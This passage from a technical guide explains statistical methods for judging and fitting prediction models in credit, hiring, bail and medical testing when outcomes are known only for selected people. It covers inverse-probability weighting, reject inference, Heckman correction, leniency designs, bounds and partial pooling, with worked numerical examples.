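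A noisier signal can hurt good applicants. Suppose creditworthiness in a group has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the lender approves anyone it estimates at 1 or more. An applicant's true value is 2, and the lender sees a single signal of it. If the signal's error has a variance of 0.5, the lender gives the signal a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, and its estimate averages 1.33. If the error variance is 2, the weight falls to a third and the estimate averages 0.67, so the lender will usually reject this applicant.

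Fitting the model required the default rate among borrowers who were only just approved. This was estimated from the timing of examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans in those areas in the months around an exam. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and has 3 extra defaults, the default rate among these borrowers is 30%. If lenders' information were worthless, they would default no more often than the average borrower, so the gap between the two default rates indicates how much lenders know.

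Under this model, the standard deviation of the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. The researchers then gave both groups equally precise scores and recalculated the lender's decisions.

| | Approved now | Approved with equally precise scores | Gap now | Gap with equally precise scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 37.4% | 45.4% | 17.1 points | 9.1 points |
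| Low-income applicants | 35.7% | 36.5% | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |

The paper's summary describes a reduction of about half for disadvantaged groups, but that applies only to the racial gap, and the income gap barely changed. The low-income estimates are also weaker, because the effect of exams on lending to that group is less certain and its default rate at the margin, 13.8%, has a standard error of 7.9 points. Both calculations assume competitive lenders, normally distributed errors, and no change in applicants' true risk.

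### Later studies of credit scores

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They studied calibration instead of AUC. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years. The score therefore understated the difference in risk between the groups. The error was largest for people in their twenties, who have short credit histories, and settled at a lower level by about age 30.

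People who repaid reliably faced the opposite problem. Among those who did not fall seriously behind in the next four years, Black people had scores about 70 points lower than White people. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports a gap of more than 30 points among 25-year-olds with spotless records before and after that age. The gap shrinks by more than half by middle age. A score can remove both kinds of error only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same default rate.

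Bakker and colleagues found the same calibration pattern when they built their own predictions from the files. Like Blattner and Nelson, they therefore attribute it to the information in the files and not to VantageScore's formula. The two studies differ on who defaults more. Among mortgage borrowers at the margin of approval, Blattner and Nelson found similar default rates, 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. Bakker and colleagues suggest that mortgage lenders use information beyond the score, which could offset the score's errors.

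Noise can also cause poor calibration even when the formula has no flaw. People whose scores are unusually good for their group have, on average, had some luck, and their true risk is closer to the group's average. If one group's average risk is higher, its members will default more often than others with the same score. A separate model could correct this by raising every prediction for that group, but the ranking within the group, and so its AUC, would stay the same. A separate model can therefore be useful even if the AUC gap doesn't change.

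In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) present their results as contradicting Blattner and Nelson's. They combined a neural network with boosted trees and trained the model on credit records from a sample of a million US households. Its AUC was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used credit score, and its advantage was largest for young, low-income and minority borrowers. Among people the conventional score rated "subprime", 17% of those the new model placed in a safer category, "near prime", defaulted, compared with 48% of those it also rated subprime.

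A better model can help a disadvantaged group considerably and still leave most of the accuracy gap in place, so the findings contradict each other less than they seem to. In Blattner and Nelson's own tests, replacing VantageScore with boosted trees raised the AUC from 0.774 to 0.840 for minority applicants and from 0.829 to 0.887 for others. Minority applicants gained slightly more, but the gap shrank only from 0.055 to 0.047.

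Studies also disagree about whether more accurate scores move minority borrowers up or down the ranking. Albanesi and Vamossy found that their model usually ranked minority borrowers higher than the conventional score did, partly because it gave less weight to the length of a credit history. By contrast, *Predictably Unequal?*, a study of US mortgages, found that a more flexible model was more accurate for every group but lowered Black and Hispanic borrowers relative to White and Asian ones. Bakker and colleagues also expect more accurate scores to widen the racial gap in average scores. They had census records of each person's race, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy inferred race from census data for most of their sample and had direct records only for people with mortgages. Bakker and colleagues found that estimates based on postcodes understate racial differences in scores, but nobody has shown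 that this explains the disagreement.

### When a group's share of the data matters

Reweighting had little effect in Blattner and Nelson's test, and a study from December 2025 helps explain when to expect that. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues took models already trained on chest X-rays, skin images or online comments and trained them further on a fixed number of examples, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Accuracy did not change for some groups. The steepest slope was 0.14, equivalent to a rise of 14 percentage points in accuracy across the full range.

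The best guide to how much a group's accuracy depended on the mix of groups in the data was how differently the model represented the two groups internally, in the numbers it computes just before making a prediction. Whether the group was scarce in the original data or had been predicted badly was not a consistent guide. Alloula and colleagues compared only cases with the same outcome and measured the separation between the groups' representations from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They proved that if the separation is at most ε and only the model's final step changes, a new mix of groups can change one group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With a separation of 0.02, that is 4 percentage points plus the overall change.

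In two large X-ray models, balancing the data by type of image raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. When the researchers trained a model to represent groups more similarly, its sensitivity fell, but only from a slope of 0.01 to 0.00, so the evidence that representing groups differently causes sensitivity is weak.

An employer or lender could try a similar check on application data by testing how well the recorded details predict group membership, first among people who succeeded and then among those who failed. If they predict almost nothing, the details are equally good evidence in both groups, and only the overall success rate can differ. Changing the group's share of the data should then make little difference to how the model ranks its members. With only 27 hires in the smaller group, however, chance alone would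 make the groups look different, and Alloula and colleagues warn that their measure overstates separation in small samples. Their experiments also held the total number of examples constant, so they are weak evidence about a firm that could add outcomes from one group while keeping all those from the other.

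## Estimate the outcomes of people who were rejected

An analyst who has measured and explained an accuracy gap among selected people may still not know how the model performs on rejected applicants. Nobody can look up their outcomes, so every method of estimating them requires an assumption. The simplest methods assume that the organisation's records include everything that influenced selection. Others rely on randomly assigned decision-makers or outside facts, or give a range of possible answers.

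### Weighting by the inverse chance of selection

Inverse-probability weighting lets each selected person stand for similar people who were not selected. The analyst first fits a model of the selection decision to all applicants, which gives each one an estimated chance of selection, e(x). A selected person then gets a weight of 1/e(x). Somebody who had a one-in-five chance gets a weight of 5 and stands for four rejected applicants as well as themselves. For N applicants,

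estimated average outcome = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/e(xᵢ),

where the sum covers only selected people. To train a model, the analyst multiplies each person's error by the same weight.

The weights can also correct a test of the model. To estimate the true positive rate among all applicants, the analyst takes the held-out people who succeeded, adds up the weights of those the model would select, and divides by the total weight of all who succeeded.

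The method requires overlap, and selection must have depended only on recorded details and chance, so it cannot correct for information that recruiters used but did not record. In the earlier phone-call example, recruiters accepted half of group B, so each accepted person gets a weight of 2. The weighted success rate is still 80%, although the group's true rate is 50%.

Even when both conditions hold, weighting can make estimates for a small group less precise. Suppose 380 people from a group apply to a firm, which interviews 40 of them.

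| Applicants | Number | Chance of interview | Interviewed | Weight | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an employee referral | 180 | 1 in 5 | 36 | 5 | 18 |
| Without a referral | 200 | 1 in 50 | 4 | 50 | 1 |

The firm hired 19 of the 40, or 47.5%. The weighted estimate for all 380 applicants is (18 × 5 + 1 × 50)/380, or 37%. A different decision about just one of the four people without referrals would change the estimate by 13 percentage points, to 50% if the firm had hired two of them or 24% if it had hired none.

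The effective sample size summarises this loss. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw².

Here the effective sample size is 380²/(36 × 5² + 4 × 50²), or about 13. With a success rate near one half, 40 equally weighted outcomes have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, and 13 have a margin of about 27. Many analysts cap large weights to reduce this loss of precision. A cap of 10 would raise the effective sample size to 37, but the 200 applicants without referrals would then count as only 40, and the estimate would go back up to 45%.

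In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) calculated the effective sample size for a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. It accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so about 250 new borrowers had to represent 3,872 new applicants. One accepted person had a weight of 307, and the 4,000 outcomes provided only as much information as about 342 equally weighted ones. Among existing customers alone, the largest weight was 50 and the effective sample size was about 1,950. But leaving out new customers wouldn't solve the problem, because the bank most needs to estimate their outcomes.

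Firm selection rules make this problem worse. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) point out that decisions based on a threshold push the estimated chances of selection towards 0 or 1, which makes weighted estimates unstable. Estimates from "doubly robust" methods, which combine the weights with a model of the outcome, also become unstable.

Weighting is not always necessary. If selection depended only on recorded details, applicants with the same details have the same chance of success whether or not the organisation selected them, so a model flexible enough to learn how those details relate to success needs no weights. Weights help when the model is too simple to fit everyone well, because they make it fit best for the details most common among all applicants, rather than among those selected. With a small group and a reasonably flexible model, an analyst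 might therefore train without weights and use them only to estimate accuracy among all applicants.

### Reject inference

Reject inference is the credit industry's name for methods that guess how rejected applicants would have repaid. Documentation from the software company MathWorks describes the usual steps. The analyst fits a logistic regression to accepted applicants and uses it to infer outcomes for rejected ones. The analyst then fits a new model to the combined records and validates the result.

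The methods differ mainly in how they assign the missing outcomes. Simple extrapolation gives each rejected applicant whichever outcome has the higher predicted probability under the first model. Fuzzy augmentation enters each applicant twice, once as a repayment and once as a default, and weights the two entries by their predicted probabilities. Parcelling sorts applicants into bands by score and assigns each band a default rate, which analysts often set higher than the rate among borrowers with the same scores.

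Simple extrapolation can exaggerate the first model's predictions. Suppose the model gives each of 100 rejected applicants a 30% chance of default. That implies 30 expected defaults, but simple extrapolation labels all 100 loans as repaid. If the predicted chance were 60%, it would label all 100 as defaults.

Fuzzy augmentation would correctly record the equivalent of 30 defaults and 70 repayments. But refitting an ordinary logistic regression to the enlarged data gives exactly the same weights as before, because the added records exactly match the predictions of the model that produced them. Only the reported precision changes. If a group has 40 real outcomes and the analyst adds 340 inferred ones, the software counts all 380 as real and reports confidence intervals about three times too narrow. Parcelling can change the model, but only through the default rates the analyst chose.

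Errors can also build up when a lender repeatedly retrains its model. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, summarises simulations from a study with Ricardo Baeza-Yates. A simulated lender started with a random sample of borrowers, used its model to approve or reject new applicants, and retrained after each of ten rounds. In one dataset, the true default rate was 22.0%. By the tenth round, defaults made up 17.1% of the training data if the lender used only accepted applicants, and 26.8% if it used simple extrapolation. Fuzzy augmentation kept the share of defaults close to the true rate.

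Choosing a method by its accuracy would have favoured simple extrapolation, which distorted the training data. It had the highest accuracy of the seven strategies in all six experimental set-ups. Even a lender that could see every applicant's true outcome had lower accuracy than one that trained only on accepted applicants. The evidence on recall, the share of actual defaults that a model identifies, is less clear. Scarone reports that simple extrapolation had the highest recall, but Bücker cites the same study as showing that recall can collapse under reject inference.

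Specialists disagree about whether reject inference helps. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to chance, while others think it can improve performance moderately. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) supports a cautious version, which repeatedly infers outcomes for selected rejected applicants and adds those applicants to the training data. The best models used inferred outcomes for only about 3% to 9% of rejected applicants. Using more made the training data more like the applicant pool, but errors in the inferred outcomes reduced accuracy. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* describes another selective method, which excludes unusual applicants and keeps only confident predictions. Its tests also showed a trade-off between standard accuracy and a measure of how well the lender chooses whom to reject.

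Selective methods may do little for a rarely selected group. They will tend to leave out the group's rejected applicants if the model is least certain about them or if they look unusual compared with past borrowers. Mirpourian (2024), in *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference*, covers matching on the estimated chance of acceptance, which assigns rejected applicants the outcomes of accepted people who had a similar chance. Matching requires the same assumptions as weighting, and it is also limited for such a group because few accepted members supply few matches.

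### Modelling selection and outcome together

Selection models try to allow for information that the decision-maker saw and the data do not contain. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, describe reject inference as a problem of this kind, in which a missing variable affects both acceptance and repayment. The best-known remedy, the Heckman correction, uses two equations:

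- An applicant is selected if z + u is above zero, where z is a weighted sum of recorded details and u is everything else that influenced the decision.
- The outcome is y = xβ + v, where xβ is the part that recorded details predict and v is the rest.

If u and v follow a joint normal distribution, with u scaled to have a variance of 1, the average outcome among selected people is

xβ + ρσ × λ(z), with λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z).

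Here ρ is the correlation between u and v, σ is the standard deviation of v, Φ(z) is the chance of selection and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. λ(z) measures how unusual a selected person's unrecorded qualities are likely to be. It is 0.20 for someone who had a 90% chance of selection, 0.80 at 50% and 2.06 at 5%. If ρσ is 0.3 grade points, admitted students who had a 5% chance of admission will earn grades about 0.6 points higher, on average, than all applicants with the same recorded details would have earned. The difference is about 0.06 points for students who had a 90% chance.

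The analyst fits the selection equation to all applicants, calculates λ(z) for each selected person, and adds it as a predictor in the outcome regression. The coefficient on λ(z) is an estimate of ρσ. The analyst then predicts outcomes for applicants in general using xβ alone.

The weakness is that λ(z) is nearly straight over long stretches. For chances of selection between about 2% and 50%, which include most members of a rarely selected group, it stays within about 0.06 of a straight line. If both equations use the same details, the outcome regression can barely separate the effect of selection from the effects of those details. The answer then depends on the slight curve in λ(z), and so on the assumption of a normal distribution. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) notes that yes-or-no outcomes make such models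 even harder to fit, and that the estimates may be wrong without further restrictions.

The usual solution is to find a variable that affects selection but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, such as how many applications a recruiter had to read that day. This variable goes only in the selection equation, so λ(z) can differ between people whose other details are the same.

Another approach reverses these requirements by using a shadow variable, which predicts the outcome but has no effect on selection among people with the same outcome and other details. Bücker co-wrote a 2013 study of the German bank that used the number of months at the applicant's current address, because it had almost no detectable effect on acceptance. In the reanalysis, Bücker found that it barely predicted default either, with a test statistic of 0.33 compared with a common minimum of 10.

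The resulting estimate was very imprecise. The best estimate was that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for someone who would repay as for an otherwise similar person who would default. The 95% range ran from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times, and Bücker has not established that even this range is wide enough. The bank's staff may therefore have had anything from almost no useful private information to enough to predict default almost perfectly.

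None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics was a suitable shadow variable, because the only strong predictor of default, the credit bureau score, also strongly affected acceptance. Bücker found the same problem in 1,839,397 LendingClub applications from 2014, where the credit score affected funding about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

Bücker proves that we should expect this. If a lender accepts people according to the score that best predicts default, any characteristic that improves the score also affects acceptance, so it cannot be a shadow variable. A characteristic that is only partly useful to the lender has less effect on acceptance, but it also predicts default less well, so it does not help much. An analyst should look instead for patterns the lender's formula could not represent. For example, default might be most common among the youngest and oldest applicants,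 while the formula allows only a straight-line effect of age.

### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

When an organisation assigns cases to decision-makers at random, each decision-maker receives a similar mix of people. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants, of whom 28% miss court or commit a new offence, and another releases 90%, of whom 32% do. Extending a straight line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate that 34% of defendants would miss court or commit a new offence if judges released everyone, including those who stayed in jail.

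The method works even if judges use private information, and it does not require a theory of how they decide. But it assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, and that the trend from strict to lenient judges continues up to a release rate of 100%. The most lenient judge provides a partial check on the estimate. If this judge released 90% of defendants and 32% of those released misbehaved, the rate for all defendants must be between 28.8% and 38.8%, depending on how many of the other 10% would have misbehaved.

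*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) applied this method to 567,687 New York City bail cases from November 2008 to November 2013. A rotating schedule assigned the cases to 265 judges. The judges released 76% of White defendants and 69% of Black defendants, and some judges released 85% or more of the people they saw. Among those released, 27% of White defendants and 34% of Black defendants missed court or were arrested again.

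The researchers first fitted a conventional model, a linear regression, to data on released defendants. It used 12 details about age, sex, current charges and criminal history, but not race. They then tested whether it gave Black defendants higher risk scores than White defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning the same outcome if released. This test also requires the outcomes that jailed defendants would have had if released.

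A linear model, however, can be calculated without each person's missing outcome, using only a few averages across all defendants, such as the overall misconduct rate and the share of defendants who both have a prior felony conviction and would misbehave if released. The researchers calculated each average among the people each judge released, then extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

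The gap in risk scores is the sum of each detail's contribution, which is the model's weight on that detail multiplied by the racial difference in it among people with the same misconduct potential. For example, prior felony convictions were more common among Black defendants than among White defendants with the same potential. If a conviction added 10 points to the risk score, and convictions were 6 percentage points more common among these Black defendants, this detail would add 0.6 points to the gap. To remove the gap, the researchers subtracted the racial difference from each detail and then refitted the model.

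| Model | Black–White gap in risk scores, same misconduct potential | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, fitted to released defendants | 2.5 points | 0.24 |
| Corrected for selection | 2.7 points | 12.5% lower |
| Corrected for selection, racial differences removed | 0, by design | 12.1% lower |

The 2.5-point gap means that Black defendants' scores were about 8% higher. Correcting for selection produced all of the improvement in accuracy but did not reduce the gap. Removing the racial differences closed the gap and kept nearly all of that improvement. When the researchers ignored selection and estimated the racial differences from released defendants alone, a gap of only 0.2 to 0.4 points remained. In this setting, an organisation without randomly assigned decision-makers could have removed most of the gap, but without the improvement in accuracy.

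The accuracy figures are estimates based on the extended trends, since nobody observed what jailed defendants would have done if released. The adjusted model also uses race explicitly, and Arnold and colleagues say its legal status in the United States is unclear.

### Leniency estimates for a small group

Extending the trend greatly reduces precision. In the bail study, the gap had a standard error of 0.3 points for the conventional model and 1.0 point for the model corrected for selection. The corrected model's estimated gap also depended on the choice of curve. It was 2.1 points with a straight line, 2.7 with the researchers' preferred flexible curve and 4.2 with a quadratic. These results come from 270,188 cases with White defendants and 297,499 with Black defendants, so they do not show how the method performs for a small group.

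A standard formula for straight-line regression gives a rough answer. If n selected people have recorded outcomes, the estimated success rate at 100% selection has a standard error of about

(σ/√n) × √[1 + (1 − m)²/s²],

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, m is the average selection rate and s is the standard deviation of selection rates across decision-makers. The second factor is the cost of extending the line.

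Suppose judges release 72% of defendants on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points across judges, and 30% of released defendants misbehave. The second factor is then about 4. With the bail study's 410,479 released defendants, the standard error is 0.3 points. With 1,000, it is 6 points, and the 95% margin is about 12 points either way. With 250, the standard error is 12 points and the margin is 23.

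The method would fail for the 460 Black and Hispanic interviewees at the Fortune 500 firm. The firm interviewed about 5% of applicants, so the line would have to extend from 5% to 100%. If screeners' interview rates had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error would be about 53 points.

An analyst could reduce the error by assuming that outcomes change with leniency at the same rate in both groups, and estimating that rate mainly from the larger group. This assumes that decision-makers judged both groups equally well, which may be untrue for a group they rarely selected. A safer choice is to estimate the success rate only up to the selection rate of the most lenient decision-makers. The estimate would then apply to the extra people an organisation might accept if it became somewhat less strict, not to everyone who applied.

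### Adding outside knowledge

Sometimes an organisation knows the overall rate of an outcome from another source. If the firm in the phone-call example knew that group B's overall success rate was 50%, and saw 80% of the accepted half succeed, it could correctly calculate the rejected half's success rate as (0.50 − 0.5 × 0.80)/0.5 = 0.20, or 20%.

Balachandar and colleagues use this idea in a model of medical testing. Each patient's risk depends on recorded details and one unrecorded factor, such as pain that the doctor can see. The chance of being tested rises with risk and may also depend on other things, such as access to healthcare. They add a prevalence constraint, which fixes the overall rate of disease at a known value, and an expertise constraint, which assumes that certain details affect testing only through their effect on risk. For example, if two patients have the same risk of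 cancer, the taller one is no more likely to be tested.

The researchers proved that, in a version of the model equivalent to Heckman's, fixing one unknown at its true value does not, on average, make the other estimates less precise, and usually makes them more precise. In 200 artificial datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, both constraints generally narrowed the intervals and brought the estimates closer to the truth, but the expertise constraint did not make the estimated importance of unrecorded information more accurate. They generated each dataset from the same model they then fitted, so these tests don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

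They also studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram in the ten years after joining, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers used national statistics to set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among women without a mammogram. The model's risk estimates predicted diagnoses, and its estimates of who got tested matched known public health policies.

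For a rarely selected group, this method relies heavily on the outside estimate of the whole group's success rate. If an employer selected only 5% of a group, the estimated success rate among the other 95% is almost the same as that assumed rate. The rate must also describe the group's applicants to this employer, because applicants for a job or a loan can differ greatly from the general population. An expertise constraint needs similar care, because an analyst who assumes that race affects selection only through expected performance cannot use the model to detect racial bias in selection. The researchers avoided this problem by exempting race and socioeconomic details from the constraint.

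Chang and Wiens deal with a different problem, in which doctors test one group less often and the records count everyone without a test as healthy. Their method starts with two models, one that predicts illness using tested patients, and one that uses each patient's details and group to predict whether a doctor ordered a test. It then repeats two steps:

1. Keep the results of tested patients, and replace each untested patient's "healthy" label with the predicted chance of illness.
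2. Refit the illness model to these labels, with a penalty for giving a high risk to an untested patient who was likely to get a test.

The penalty increases with a patient's chance of being tested, and is zero for patients whom doctors never test. Suppose the model currently predicts 30% for an untested patient. If it could adjust each prediction separately, one refit would lower that to about 24% for a patient who had a 90% chance of a test, but only to 29% for one who had a 10% chance. Predictions therefore fall less for the group that doctors test less often, which offsets some of the bias in the original labels.

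The researchers checked the method using hospital records of 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had received a test for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They treated the recorded diagnoses as correct, hid some of them according to simulated testing rules, and compared the predictions with the hidden diagnoses. The method reduced the difference in performance between groups without lowering overall AUC compared with other methods, both in these records and in artificial data.

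The method assumes that the recorded details are enough to predict illness, and that group membership adds nothing once those details are known. An employer can partly check the second assumption by comparing the success rates of selected people who have the same details but belong to different groups. If the rates differ, either the same details predict different outcomes in different groups, or selection depended on unrecorded information. The method is unsuitable in both cases.

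### Reporting a range

An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can report the full range of answers that fit the data. As in Mansouri's example, the range for a success rate is then as wide as the share of applicants with no recorded outcome. The Fortune 500 firm interviewed about 4% of its Black and Hispanic applicants, so the share it would have hired if it had interviewed everyone could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 96%.

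The range is more useful if we limit how much private information could have influenced selection. Suppose that among people with the same recorded details, those who would succeed are between 1/k and k times as likely to be selected as those who would fail. A k of 1 means that private information had no influence. The table applies this limit to the phone-call example.

| Limit, k | Possible success rate for all of group B |
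|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 1.65 | 71% to 87% |
| 4 | 50% to 90% |
| No limit | 40% to 90% |

The true rate is 50%. The true ratio is 4, because 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones made a good impression. An analyst who chose a limit of 1.65 would report a range that excludes the true rate. The analyst cannot determine the right limit from the data, and so should show how the conclusion changes as k increases.

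Bücker did this for the German bank's 5,908 existing customers, using nine weights in a credit-scoring model that were statistically significant among accepted applicants. Among all existing customers who applied, three of the nine were no longer significant even with k equal to 1. Their estimates had not changed, but their standard errors were larger because the bank knew less about the people it had rejected. With k at 1.65, and allowing for sampling error, only the weight for the lowest category of credit bureau score was still clearly positive or negative.

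Ranges can also help an organisation compare decision rules. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova studied how much the disparity between groups can vary among models of similar accuracy when labels are selective. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They measure accuracy by the share of each group that a rule misclassifies, and unfairness by the difference between the groups' selection rates. The frontier is the set of results where no other rule can improve one of these measures without worsening another.

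If selection depended only on recorded details and overlap holds, the data determine a single frontier, which can be estimated with inverse-probability weights. Without an assumption about selection, many frontiers are possible. An organisation can still test whether another rule would be more accurate than its current one for both groups without increasing the difference in their selection rates. It fills in every missing outcome with the value that makes the current rule correct. If the other rule is still more accurate for both groups, it would be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are.

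Suppose a lender's current rule would reject 100 past applicants of one kind. The lender approved 80 of them at the time, of whom 72 repaid and 8 defaulted. The test assumes that the other 20 would have defaulted. Rejecting everyone is wrong about 72 people, and approving everyone is wrong about 28, so approval is more accurate regardless of what those 20 would have done. But if the lender had approved only 20 of the 100, and 18 had repaid, the test would assume 80 defaults among the rest. Rejection would be wrong about 18 people and approval about 82.

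As the second case shows, the test can find an improvement for a group only if outcomes are recorded for more than half of some type of applicant in that group. The test will usually find no improvement for a group that an organisation has seldom selected, even if a much better rule exists. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied their methods to real data.

### Assumptions and signs of failure

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Sign of failure |
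|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | Selection depended only on recorded details, and every kind of applicant had some chance | All applications, with outcomes for every kind of applicant | A few people have most of the weight |
| Reject inference | The pattern among accepted people also holds for rejected ones, or the analyst knows how it differs | All applications | Intervals narrow although no real outcomes were added |
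| Heckman correction | Unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution | Something that affects selection but not the outcome | Small changes to either equation greatly change the results |
| Shadow variable | A detail predicts the outcome but does not affect selection among people with the same outcome and other details | Such a detail for all applicants | The detail barely predicts the outcome |
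| Comparison by leniency | Assignment is random, decision-makers affect outcomes only through selection, and the trend continues | Who decided each case, with some decision-makers selecting nearly everyone | Straight and curved trends give different answers |
| Known overall rate | The outside rate applies to these applicants | A reliable rate for the group | The implied rate among rejected applicants is implausible |
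| Correction for unequal testing | Group affects selection but not the outcome, given the recorded details | All applications and group membership | Selected people with the same details succeed at different rates in different groups |
| Range of answers | Private information had limited influence, or no assumption | All applications | The range is too wide to support a decision |

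## Fit a model when one group is small

After deciding how to treat rejected applicants, an analyst still has to fit a model to the recorded outcomes. The fitting method determines how much predictions for a rarely selected group depend on its own outcomes and how much on everyone else's. None of the methods below corrects for selection, so an analyst who relies on inverse-probability weights must also include them in the fit.

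### Pooled, separate or partly shared

A pooled model with group-specific terms is a compromise between a plain pooled model and separate models. The simplest term is a group indicator, which raises or lowers every prediction for the group by the same amount (in log-odds for logistic regression).

A group indicator is enough when the other predictors work equally well in both groups but the average outcome differs. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* describes a possible case among 487 stroke patients in northern Israel. A pooled model ranked patients by risk of death about equally well in the Jewish and Arab groups. But 31 Jewish patients died when the model predicted 25.4 deaths, and 10 Arab patients died when it predicted 15.6. Shifting each group's predictions would correct both totals, although with so few deaths, chance could explain either discrepancy on its own.

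Adding a group indicator hardly changes the ranking within a group, but it can move many people across a cut-off. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a study of emergency department patients, adding race left overall accuracy at 76.75%, but the true positive rate fell from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, adding race to boosted trees raised the AUC only from 0.688 to 0.689. But the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who are predicted to have it, rose from 47% to 57% for Black patients.

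If the weights differ too, the analyst can let every detail have its own effect in the small group. Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024), in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*, write the small group's weights as the larger group's weights plus a set of differences. They then minimise

Σ (1/nₖ) × (sum of squared errors in group k) + Σ λₖ × (sum of the absolute sizes of group k's terms),

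where nₖ is the number of people in group k. Dividing by nₖ stops the larger group from dominating the fit. The separate penalty rates, λₖ, make it less likely that the lasso will delete a pattern found only in the small group.

They simulated groups of 300 and 100 people, with 30 details about each person, of which 10 mattered. Seven of the 10 had the same weight in both groups, and three had triple the weight in the smaller one. Their method predicted the smaller group's outcomes best, slightly ahead of the joint lasso, which gives each group its own weights and penalises differences between them. The indicator did poorly because it could not represent different weights, and separate models did poorly because 100 people were too few. When no weights differed, the indicator did about as well as the new method. Separate models caught up as more weights differed.

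Smolyak and colleagues also predicted the length of hospital stays using data on 2,000 patients with respiratory diagnoses and 200 with injuries. Their method again did best for the smaller group but not for the larger one. A hospital could use their method for the smaller group and another model for the larger one.

Simply pooling all groups in one model sometimes works just as well. Separate credit models barely changed the gap that Blattner and Nelson measured. Albanesi and Vamossy fitted one machine-learning model to everyone and reached an AUC of 0.88 for minority borrowers, compared with 0.80 for the conventional score. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of AI in education, describes research on dropout from online courses in which separate models failed to reduce bias and could worsen it for some groups, because each model had limited data.

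### Partial pooling

Partial pooling starts from the overall pattern and gives more weight to the group's own pattern as its outcomes accumulate. Suppose 5 of the 30 people selected from a group succeeded (16.7%), and the rate across all groups is 10%. The partially pooled estimate for the group would fall between those two rates.

1. Express the overall pattern as a number of imaginary earlier cases, which statisticians call a prior. A prior worth 70 people at 10% contains 7 successes and 63 failures.
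2. Add the group's real outcomes. This gives 12 successes among 100 people.
3. Divide to get the estimate, which is 12%.

The group's own rate has a weight of 30/(30 + 70), or 30%. If the group had 50 successes among 300 people, its own rate would still be 16.7%, but the weight would be 81% and the estimate 15.4%. The 95% interval for the group of 30 runs from 7% to 34% without the prior and from 6% to 19% with it. The narrower interval is trustworthy only if the prior is reasonable.

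A prior weighted as 70 people corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points in the groups' true success rates. If the groups differ more than that, the prior should be weighted as fewer people. With ten or more groups, a hierarchical model can estimate this spread from the data along with its other parameters, but with only two, the analyst must set the prior's strength by cross-validation or from outside knowledge.

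For a regression weight, the analyst can use the empirical Bayes formula given earlier for accuracy rates. The estimate is the average weight across groups plus a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of the difference between the group's own weight and that average, where τ is the typical true difference between groups and s is the standard error of the group's own weight. Suppose the weight on work experience averages 0.30 across groups, τ is 0.10, and a small group's own estimate is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.15. The fraction is 0.31, so the estimate is 0.24. If the standard error were 0.03, the estimate would be 0.12. Large groups have small standard errors, so partial pooling barely changes their weights.

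In the earlier example with 20 details, the pooled model had a misfit of 0.05 for the smaller group. The table adds a blend, which is a weighted average of the pooled and separate models' predictions, with the best possible weight on the separate model. Errors are in units of the noise variance.

| Outcomes in the group | Pooled model's error | Separate model's error | Blend's error | Weight on separate model |
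|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.044 | 11% |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.036 | 27% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.0037 | 93% |

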